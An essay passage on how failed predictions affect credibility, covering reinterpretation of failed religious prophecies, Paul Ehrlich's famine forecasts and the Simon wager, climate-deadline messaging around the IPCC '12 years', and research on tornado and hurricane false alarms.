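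The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book counts this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book uses this to show how much energy the group was now putting into recruiting. Some of Kelly's own evidence faces a similar objection. Several of the most vivid notes date from 18 and 19 December, after the aliens had missed a first promised pickup, so Festinger could have counted that recruiting as a response to failure. The evidence from the spring, summer and early autumn does not have this problem.

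Kelly's second finding is that the researchers helped to cause what they reported. Martin's group took Riecken for a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. One observer invented a dream about a man saving her from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken, pretending to be losing his faith, asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and declared that his own doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead's reply is still a striking example of someone clinging to a belief because of what he has given up for it, but nobody can say whether he or Martin would have kept believing without Riecken's involvement.

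The group then fell apart, although *When Prophecy Fails* attributes this to legal threats against Martin and the Laugheads. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She later took the name Sister Thedra and gathered new followers, who published 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly found no defense of the 1954 prophecy in any of them. Accounts of how many people believed also conflict. The book describes 33 people at the Michigan meetings, of whom only eight were heavily committed, but a year later Festinger wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members had believed completely.

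Kelly's claim that Martin recanted is a little too strong. As The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails* points out, she suggested that the promised rescue might have been spiritual, and only later conceded that nobody could give exact dates. She and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. Kelly answers that Festinger and his co-authors judged the Millerites, a 19th-century Christian movement, on their belief in their particular prophecy, not in Christianity in general, and that the same standard should apply to Martin. That seems fair. The original case still shows only that some committed people defended a failed prediction for a few days, with encouragement from the researchers.

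Other researchers looked for a rise in recruiting after failed prophecies and generally did not find one. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, objects that scholars have reduced the whole theory to this one test. The lack of a rise does not rule out a weaker and more plausible claim, that believers reinterpret a failed prophecy to keep most of their beliefs.

### How believers explain a miss

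The simplest way to reinterpret a failed prediction is to set a new date. William Miller, an American student of the Bible, expected Christ to return in 1843. When that prediction failed, many of his roughly 50,000 followers settled on 21 March 1844, and then on 22 October 1844, which Adventists remember as the Great Disappointment. Some Millerites later named other years, including 1854. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, notes that fewer people accepted each new date than the one before.

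Others conclude that the event did happen, but invisibly. Hiram Edson, a Millerite leader in Port Gibson, New York, waited in his barn with other believers until dawn on 23 October 1844. Soon afterwards he decided that Miller had the day right but had mistaken the event, and that Christ had entered the inner room of the temple in heaven for the first time instead of coming to earth. The people who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists, who had 16.3 million members when Augenblick and colleagues wrote. Their church kept the 1844 date but stopped setting new ones. Camping reinterpreted his failed prediction in the same way, as a "spiritual judgment", but he still predicted the end for October.

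A group can also treat a failed prediction as a test of faith. Around 1960, about 135 members of an American Pentecostal group spent 42 days in fallout shelters awaiting a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they said yes. They reread the recorded prophecies, found that none had predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn the world.

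According to Martin's message about the cancelled flood, the group had prevented the disaster. Defenders of the Y2K repairs make a similar claim, but they can point to faults that engineers found and fixed, whereas Martin's followers had no way to check whether a flood had ever been coming.

If a prophecy includes conditions, believers can say that these were not met. Islamic State taught that a great final battle would take place at Dabiq, a town in northern Syria, and lost the town to Turkish-backed rebels in October 2016. Its supporters said this could not be the prophesied battle, because the messianic leader had not appeared and the required coalition of eighty nations had not arrived, according to the scholar Will McCants, quoted in *The Failure of Prophecy and the Future of IS* (Dawson, 2017). An unmet condition is a fair excuse if people know the conditions in advance and can see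 whether they hold. The supporters stressed these conditions only when Islamic State was about to lose Dabiq, after it had celebrated taking the town in 2014 as prophetically important.

Plainly admitting error seems to be the least common response to a failed prediction. Miller told his followers, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment," but Melton says only an extreme minority of them took this position.

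Believers who want their movement to last have good reason to stop naming dates. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, a 64-year-old English prophet, announced that she would give birth to a messianic child. She died without doing so, and a follower named George Turner taught that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. This satisfied many believers, but Turner lost his credibility after adding that the child would return in 1820. They then turned to John Wroe, who said that the child would return after a period of testing, but not how long it would last. Nothing could prove Wroe wrong, so his success is evidence that vague predictions are safe to make, not that he had any insight.

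### Do most groups survive?

Comparative reviews long supported the view that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Dawson, a sociologist of religion, concludes from several decades of research that the vast majority do, at least in the immediate aftermath. Melton argues that they survive because the prediction matters less to them than outsiders think. A church also has other beliefs, rituals and friendships, which members can keep while deciding that someone miscalculated.

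In a second paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that these reviews suffer from survivorship bias, because a surviving church is much easier to find than a group that broke up after its date passed. He also thinks the reviewers misread their own cases. Of five groups that Melton listed as survivors, Kelly counts two that disintegrated at once, one that lost many members and one whose fate nobody can verify. Martin's group was on both Melton's list and Dawson's. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group.

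This disagreement is partly about how long a group has to last to count as a survivor, since one that stays together for a month but disbands within two years could support either side. Kelly's criticism of the samples is convincing, but nobody has a full list of groups that named a date, so his own count can't show how often they survive either. His finding about which groups do better seems more useful. Groups that take their dates from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible fare better than those that rely on one person's revelations. Edson could decide that Miller had misread the Bible and still believe in it, whereas Martin's followers had little other basis for their beliefs if they stopped trusting Martin.

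Dawson lists four things that help a group survive a failed prediction: how well members have learned to think in terms of prophecy, how much they have sacrificed to prepare, how quickly and thoroughly leaders respond, and how closely members support each other. None of these depends on whether the group had good reasons for its forecast, so followers can keep trusting a source for reasons that give outsiders no grounds to trust it.

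### Keeping members and persuading strangers

The Jehovah's Witnesses' experience with 1975 suggests that strangers, who have none of those ties, react differently from members. In 1966 the Witnesses' publishing society issued a book that dated the end of 6,000 years of human history to 1975 and suggested that Christ's thousand-year reign might begin then. Later publications built on this, some more cautiously than others. The percentages below are calculated from the average number of active members each year, as given in JWfacts' *1975*, a page on a site critical of the Witnesses.

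| Year | Active Witnesses, yearly average | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,880,713 | +13.5% |
| 1975 | 2,062,449 | +9.7% |
| 1976 | 2,138,537 | +3.7% |
| 1977 | 2,117,194 | −1.0% |
| 1978 | 2,086,698 | −1.4% |
| 1979 | 2,097,070 | +0.5% |
| 1980 | 2,175,403 | +3.7% |

The total number of Jehovah's Witnesses fell by only 2.4% between 1976 and 1978, and by 1980 it had passed its old peak. But baptisms fell by a third in 1976, after substantial growth in the years following the 1966 announcement, according to Christianity Today's *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult Says Defector*. Because new converts offset departures in the totals, more than 2.4% of members may have lost faith.

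Singelenberg (1989), in *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that Dutch Witnesses did much more missionary work before 1975. Their work declined by a similar amount afterwards, which is the opposite of what Festinger's theory predicts. The date may have brought some recruiting forward. According to the Witnesses' own history in the Watchtower Online Library, disappointment over 1975 was "perhaps" partly to blame for the drop in preaching in 1977/78. In March 1980 their magazine acknowledged that some of its statements had made the hopes for 1975 sound probable rather than merely possible.

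Martin regained credibility in another way, by finding an audience that didn't know her record. Most of her 1954 followers drifted away, and a popular psychic in Detroit kept one of the undercover observers out of an important séance because the observer had ties to the Laugheads. Yet in 1985 Melton still described Martin as a significant leader among people who believed in contact with aliens. Some of her later followers seem never to have heard about the flood prediction.

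End-date groups, though, have little credibility with most outsiders to begin with. About 80% of the Adventists in the Camping experiment had heard of his prediction, but very few believed it, even though their theology was close to his. They therefore had no reason to change their minds about him when the day passed. These cases provide much evidence about committed followers but little about how the general public reacts when a forecaster it had taken seriously turns out to be wrong.

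### Comparison with evidence-based forecasts

Scientists and policy analysts who forecast catastrophes also have reputations and friendships that depend on their views, and their critics often compare them to doomsday preachers. The comparison is fair when a forecaster explains away a failed prediction the way believers do. "Collapse" and "takeover" are vague enough that someone could later claim the event had happened without most people noticing, much as Edson did with Christ's return.

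A new date is harder to judge. Camping's followers moved theirs by hours, only after each deadline had passed, and their only new evidence was that nothing had happened. Some AI forecasters have moved a date before it arrived because measured progress had been slower than expected. The audience can distinguish the two kinds of revision by checking when each was made and whether anything besides a missed date prompted it.

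Camping also presented his prediction as certain, so anyone who still trusted his method after 21 May had to reinterpret what had happened. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 20% chance doesn't have to do this after one miss, because the forecast allowed for it.

The long record of failed end dates is also weak evidence against forecasts that rest on other methods. It shows that adding up numbers in the Bible does not reveal when the world will end, but forecasts based on a climate model or a trend in AI capabilities could be right or wrong for quite different reasons.

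## Environmental catastrophe forecasts and climate deadlines

Scientists have also used measurements to predict when catastrophes would happen. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who died in March 2026 aged 93, made one of the most famous of these forecasts in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife, Anne. On the first page he wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. According to The Conversation, the book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

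### Ehrlich's famines

There were famines in the 1970s, but none on that scale, and the world's death rate fell. In 2008 Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that the green revolution, which raised harvests through new crop varieties and fertilizer, had been more successful than he and Anne expected. That explains why the forecast failed but doesn't excuse it, because he had said no crash program could prevent the famines. The interviewer remembered a milder forecast, of severe crises "unless there was a significant drop in the global birthrate". Critics would have found that version much harder to disprove, because birth rates have fallen a great deal since 1968.

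In 2015 Ehrlich said his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", as Reason's *Doomster Paul Ehrlich Unrepentant* reports. In 2018 he called the collapse of civilization within decades a "near certainty". The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) points out that his earlier failure is a reason for skepticism about the new forecast, because he may still be relying on the same mistaken premises, though it doesn't make the new forecast false.

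Ehrlich nevertheless kept an audience. In the 1980s he helped lead the campaign to warn people about nuclear winter, according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay critical of such warnings. He won many scientific awards, and newspaper reporters still sought his views half a century after the book. Kovarik (2026) notes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that detractors called him a "prophet of doom". Other scientists had reason to respect him for work unrelated to famine, because he had helped found the study of how species evolve in response to each other. His career shows that a forecaster can keep an audience after a very public failed forecast, but it doesn't show how many people stopped listening.

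### The wager with Julian Simon

Ehrlich had also said that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Under the same starting assumptions as the earlier Bayesian examples, missing a 50% forecast like this should lower an audience's trust from 50% to about 34%. The economist Julian Simon, who thought human invention would overcome shortages, offered to take that bet or a more practical one. Ehrlich could pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by then.

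Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the basket cost more than $1,000 in real terms ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and the basket lost about 58% of its real value. *The Bet* (Weeks, 2014) recounts that in the fall of 1990 Simon received a check for $576.07 and a sheet of metal prices, with no note.

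Many people took this as proof that resources were not running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 to see how much the result depended on the starting year. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 periods, and the 1980s were among the 15 worst he could have chosen. But a bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1951, so the data contain only about ten separate tests. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite used decades that didn't overlap and found that Simon would have won five of the ten. These results probably mean that either man could have won.

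Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices show how scarce resources are relative to each other, not whether resources as a whole are running out. The result was therefore weak evidence about scarcity, but it still hurt Ehrlich because he had chosen the metals and the date himself. He later wrote that he had always thought renewable resources a better measure and had accepted the bet anyway, but such an objection is much more convincing when made before the result.

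The two men never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends would get worse over ten years, including temperature, carbon dioxide levels and cropland per person. Simon refused, comparing the offer to betting on the condition of the track when he had predicted how well the athletes would perform. He would have lost 11 of the 15 bets. Ehrlich was better at predicting changes in the environment than their effects on people, who can switch materials, grow more food or move.

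A few months later, the side giving the warning won a bet on a purely physical question. Donella Meadows, a co-author of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, writes that the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a skeptic named Ellsaesser when 1990 set a temperature record on all three measures. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his opinion had not changed. Ehrlich's defenders said much the same about Simon. The historian Paul Sabin told Kestenbaum (2014) that he wondered whether the Simon wager had made matters worse by encouraging a debate in which one side predicts certain catastrophe and the other says everything will be great.

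### Seventy-nine forecasts of climate apocalypse

Ehrlich is only one forecaster, and an unusually famous one. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe by public figures, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. They found the predictions through internet searches and other online sources, then read the original texts. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release from their university, Carnegie Mellon, 48 of the 79 dates had passed uneventfully by the end of 2020. About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty.

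Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half of theirs. But forecasts with stated uncertainty had fewer search results, which Rode and Fischbeck used as a measure of visibility. The public therefore tends to see forecasts that leave uncertainty out, which deserve to lose the most credibility if they are wrong.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and later forecasts put it 21 years away. Their conclusion that the apocalypse is always about 20 years off is a little misleading. At least 37 of the 68 later forecasts had expired by the end of 2020, so more than half must have predicted an apocalypse within about 20 years, and more distant dates pulled up the average. The forecasts also came from many different people, so the steady average does not show that anyone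 kept postponing a date.

Prince Charles, now King Charles III, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people failed to act by a certain date, and gave a new date when the old one passed. His warnings also show why failed forecasts are hard to count, since a collapse might become irretrievable in a given year without anyone being able to tell until much later. Charles arguably undermined his first deadline by replacing it, but the lack of a visible collapse on that date did not prove him wrong.

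Rode and Fischbeck's method may also exaggerate how badly forecasters do. They searched the internet, which turns up predictions that people still discuss, and critics have good reason to keep discussing failed predictions of doom. The 48 misses are therefore better evidence that such forecasts are common than of how often environmental forecasts in general fail.

Rode and Fischbeck collected data on forecasts and search results, but did not measure how failed forecasts affected public trust. Rode says that repeated failures "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science", and Fischbeck says that he might stop taking forecasts seriously after seeing many fail. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they trust climate science before and after a well-known date passed, and find out which of them had heard the forecast.

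The Palladium essay at least shows that some people hold one forecaster's failures against others. It lists fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion and climate change, notes that many people now fear AI, and asks why people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilization. It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. But one essay can't show how many readers think this way, or whether they would have been skeptical without the earlier failures.

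Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to start with small, short-term predictions. They want regular forecasts of many climate variables, with stated uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate a forecaster is before judging a big claim. They also want scientists to separate a climate event from its consequences. Sea levels could rise as predicted without catastrophic flooding if people build defenses, and someone who had heard only about the flooding might wrongly blame the science. This is good advice, though 20 years of accurate sea-level forecasts would show little about whether societies will cope with the rise.

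### How "12 to 34 years" became "12 years"

Many climate warnings give a deadline for action instead of a date for the disaster. In June 2017, "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay in *Nature* by prominent scientists and policymakers, warned that if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020, the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". When the three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then rose to new highs. Yet in November 2023, campaigners were still trying to "Keep 1.5 Alive" in the run-up to that year's climate talks, according to *Why 1.5° C Matters* (Allen, 2023). The deadline may well have been right, but people who heard both messages could reasonably conclude that deadlines like this were not meant seriously.

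The most influential climate deadline came from a report on 1.5°C of warming published in October 2018 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the deadline to a 1992 treaty in which governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but gave no number. From the mid-1990s, policymakers increasingly treated 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures as the danger line, and in Paris they added 1.5°C as a more ambitious goal. Researchers had meanwhile found that peak temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, and dividing the remaining budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out at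 that rate.

The IPCC based its own estimate of the time left on observed warming. The world had warmed by about 1°C and was warming by roughly 0.2°C per decade, so it would reach 1.5°C in around 25 years. Allowing for uncertainty, the IPCC said that if warming continued at the current rate, it was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years after 2018. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so if the remaining probability is split evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030 was at most about one in six.

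The Guardian's headline that day was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In the article, Watts (2018) wrote more carefully that the world had a dozen years left to hold warming to 1.5°C, and that another half a degree would greatly increase the risk of drought, floods, extreme heat and poverty. Another outlet wrote "barely 10 years", according to Carbon Brief's roundup of the coverage. Such coverage reduced a range of years to the earliest one and presented a temperature that the world might reach as a catastrophe.

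The 12 years had some basis as a deadline for action. The IPCC also reported that, in scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. This may be why Wagner and Samaras called the deadline both "entirely wrong" and "oh so right" in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a coordinating lead author of the IPCC report, was more critical in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019). He complained that people who used the slogan left it unclear whether chaos would arrive after 12 years or the world had 12 years to avert it, and he considered both claims misleading.

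### Do deadlines help?

Asayama and colleagues warn that deadlines might make people cynical and damage the credibility of climate science if an expected disaster does not happen. A countdown suggests that disaster will strike suddenly at the deadline, but they expect most harm from climate change to be gradual and intermittent. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) describes a similar worry in *Scientific American*, that skeptics will use the 12-year deadline against scientists if the world nears 2030 in reasonable shape. Since 2030 is still ahead, nobody can yet say whether these warnings were right.

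Asayama and colleagues also think deadlines encourage the wrong behavior before they pass. A government under time pressure can look for ways to extend the deadline instead of cutting emissions. It might allow temperatures to pass 1.5°C temporarily and promise to bring them down later. Or it might reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which could hold temperatures steady while carbon dioxide kept accumulating. The government would seem to have met the deadline, but it would later have to remove huge amounts of carbon from the air to make up for the delay. They add that talk of an emergency could help leaders justify authoritarian measures, and that alarming messages mostly reach people who are already worried.

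The main argument for deadlines is that they get people to act. Running out of time is easier to grasp than a gigatonne of carbon dioxide. Asayama and colleagues concede that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, and they connect the headlines with the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Greta Thunberg began the first school strike in August 2018, seven weeks before the IPCC report, so the headlines can't have started the school strike movement, although they may have helped it grow.

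Some campaigners also reject the idea that climate deadlines are artificial. Tax Research UK, a blog that reprinted Allen's essay, objected that he had ignored tipping points, such as thawing ground that releases methane no one can put back. If warming can set off changes like this, action can come too late. That is a good reply to the claim that climate change has no thresholds, but it supports a 2030 deadline only if evidence shows a tipping point near the temperature expected then.

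Neither side in this dispute offers an experiment on deadlines. The closest evidence is a 2024 study in which a team led by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu tested 11 short ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A frightening message about the effects of climate change did the most to make people willing to share climate information on social media, but none of the 11 got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for tree planting. This suggests that a message can spread widely without getting people to do anything that takes effort. However, the frightening message was not built around a deadline, and the study measured only immediate effects, so it doesn't show how people react when a date passes.

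### Warming levels as conditional forecasts

Climate scientists also issue warnings without dates, by saying what will happen at each level of warming. The IPCC's 2018 report projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C, and that the Arctic Ocean would lose its summer sea ice about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. These conditional forecasts remain useful whether the world reaches 2°C in 2045, in 2080 or never. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used both forms the day the report came out, saying in his *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report* (2018) that we were "running out of time" and that half a degree "makes a world of difference". The newspapers that wrote of 12 or 10 years put only the message about time in their headlines.

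Warming levels also give people a reason to keep acting after they miss a target. If people miss a 2030 deadline, they could conclude that it is too late to bother. But if each half-degree of warming does more damage than the last, stopping at 1.7°C is still much better than stopping at 2°C. Future Earth quotes Allen making this point and adding that the IPCC had not drawn a boundary at 1.5°C "beyond which lie climate dragons".

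Climate projections are easier to check than most conditional forecasts because they relate amounts of warming to amounts of greenhouse gas. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and three other climate scientists compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after the scientists corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Hansen's 1988 projection showed too much warming, mainly because he expected methane and some industrial gases to increase faster than they did. He was roughly right about how much warming a given amount of gas would cause, but someone who remembered only his predicted temperatures would say he was wrong.

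This is a far better record than Ehrlich's or that of the 79 apocalypse forecasts, but the form of the forecast doesn't explain all of the difference. The modelers were predicting average temperature, which follows fairly well-understood physics, while the other forecasters were mostly predicting famine or collapse. A conditional forecast that a certain amount of warming will cause mass starvation could still fail because of human ingenuity, as Ehrlich's forecasts did. A fair comparison would use dated and conditional forecasts of the same outcome, and the climate projections come close to this. Of the 17 projections, 10 were right when judged on both emissions and physics, and 14 were right when judged on physics alone.

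People can also disagree about when a temperature threshold has been reached. Global temperatures were close to 1.9°C above pre-industrial levels in September 2023, as Allen noted, and 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C. Neither means that the world has passed the Paris goal, because scientists usually judge that by an average over two or three decades to smooth out natural variation. The world could therefore pass 1.5°C years before anyone officially confirms it.

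The level that people treat as safe has also moved. Asayama and colleagues observe that after the 2018 report, campaigners increasingly treated 1.5°C, rather than 2°C, as the limit of safety. Governments have a reason to loosen the limit. If they define success as returning to 1.5°C after a temporary overshoot, they can pass the threshold and still say they are keeping their promise.

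## False alarms in storm and tornado warnings

Researchers know much more about how people respond to false storm warnings than to failed famine forecasts or climate deadlines, because forecasters issue enough storm warnings to allow comparisons. A tornado warning is a dated forecast for a specific area and period, usually less than an hour, that advises people there to take shelter. Most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will start to ignore them, a response researchers call the cry wolf effect.

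### The false alarm ratio and missed events

A forecaster can be right by warning of a tornado that comes, which is a hit, or by staying silent when none does. A warning without a tornado is a false alarm, and a tornado without a warning is a missed event. Forecasters track the two errors with two figures:

- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits)
- Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + missed events)

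*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the US false alarm ratio for tornadoes at 74% over five years. The ratio does not measure how often warnings are issued. A county that received one warning in five years, and no tornado, has a ratio of 100%.

A game designed by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn shows why it is hard to reduce both errors at once. Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes the game, in which 354 students each ran a road maintenance company. Every night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Under the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students had a computer aid that advised them when to salt,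 and the researchers varied the probability of freezing that triggered this advice. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the game's 60 nights.

| Aid advises salt at | Times it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% eliminated 30 of the 38 false alarms, but the aid then missed 11 of the 18 freezes. The false alarm ratio fell only from 68% to 53%, because hits fell too.

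Forecasters can reduce both missed tornadoes and false alarms only by making better forecasts. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that the US National Weather Service did this for many years. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes it warned of in advance rose from about a quarter to nearly 70%, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. In 2012, the Weather Service apparently began to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The ratio fell again, but so did the share of tornadoes warned of in advance, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% from 2013 to 2016. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm false alarms do.

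### Evidence that false alarms reduce responses

In laboratory experiments published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear. This is some evidence for a cry-wolf effect, but people who feel less fear may still take shelter.

LeClerc and Joslyn measured actions, though only in a game where students decided whether to salt roads. Students whose decision aid advised salting at a 10% chance of freezing received nine more false alarms than those whose aid used a 20% threshold. They followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and some of it was sensible, since the aid with the 10% threshold gave worse advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms by another 11 but didn't significantly improve trust,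 compliance or decisions.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared the casualties of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 with the false alarm ratios of the areas they struck. They used a regression to separate the effect of false alarms from that of other factors, such as the strength of the tornado. A false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11%.

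These effects are large, and casualty counts can't be skewed by people exaggerating their own caution. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms could differ from other areas in ways the regression left out, and some of those differences might make tornadoes deadlier.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their area and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that if half of people would normally act, a ratio ten percentage points higher would reduce that share to about 45%. The estimated effect on sheltering was larger. Among people who either sheltered or did nothing, the same increase would reduce the share who sheltered from half to about 38%.

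Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result, with good reason. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and nearly a third of the participants were over 65. The 804 participants came from just 17 events, so a few unusual counties could have produced much of the pattern. Two of those events were themselves false alarms, which slightly raised their counties' false-alarm ratios and also gave residents less reason to shelter, since there was no tornado to see or hear.

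### Evidence that people keep responding

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry wolf effect in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 participants in 12 states. They used each participant's postcode to look up the warnings for that county over the previous five years, about 88% of which had been false alarms. Neither the false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a past alert.

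Lim and colleagues' study was probably large enough to detect the effect that Trainor and colleagues estimated, because its margins of error leave room for only a slight effect. If half of people would normally act, a false-alarm ratio ten points higher would reduce that share to no lower than about 48%, whereas Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies 45%. The two results therefore conflict, unless people in the Southeast differ from other Americans or the surveys measured different things.

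Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react after a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and many agreed with both. People also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Lim and colleagues concluded that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it.

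Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden than going down to the basement, so false alarms might do more damage to the credibility of hurricane warnings. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) describes a study with Susan Cutter in which interviewers questioned 271 residents of two coastal towns less than two weeks after Fran. They found that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The increase probably reflects Fran's greater strength, but the first false alarm clearly had not stopped people from leaving. About three-quarters had made the same choice both times.

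In interviews, 21% of residents said they would not leave for another hurricane. Of these, only a few blamed false alarms, and most thought their homes were safe. Yet Dow believed officials had lost a good deal of credibility. More than twice as many residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source as named the governor's office. Nearly half said their next decision would depend on the circumstances, mostly the storm's strength and path. Fewer than 2% of that group mentioned official orders.

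The interviewers met people only once, after both storms, so they could not observe trust falling between them. Dow's conclusion rests mainly on a comparison with earlier studies, in which official orders had mattered more. Even so, the South Carolina case shows a problem with judging officials' credibility only by whether people follow their advice. People can follow it because they have checked the forecast themselves, so a loss of trust in the officials could go unnoticed.

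### Why the results conflict

People don't know how many false alarms they have had. Lim and colleagues' participants put their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their guesses did not correlate with the true ratios. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%. The Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely but doesn't announce afterwards which ones were false.

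This makes Trainor and colleagues' main result puzzling. They found that a county's actual false alarm ratio predicted behavior, but people's impression of it did not. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without being able to report how common they are, as someone might stop reacting to a car alarm without counting how often it goes off. Or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected behavior.

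Studies of people's impressions of false alarms also disagree. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take protective action, but they cite a study of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found the opposite. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) matched a large regional survey to the Weather Service's archives and found that people who had experienced more errors tended to see the system as less accurate. People who saw it as less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning, though their answers may not match what they would do in a real one.

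The results seem to depend heavily on which outcome a study measured. The studies in which false alarms appear most harmful measured deaths, or actions that people recalled within a month. The most reassuring answers came from people predicting their own behavior or remembering an alert from longer ago. Casualty figures and recent actions deserve more weight than a survey in which 58% of people said they would listen more closely.

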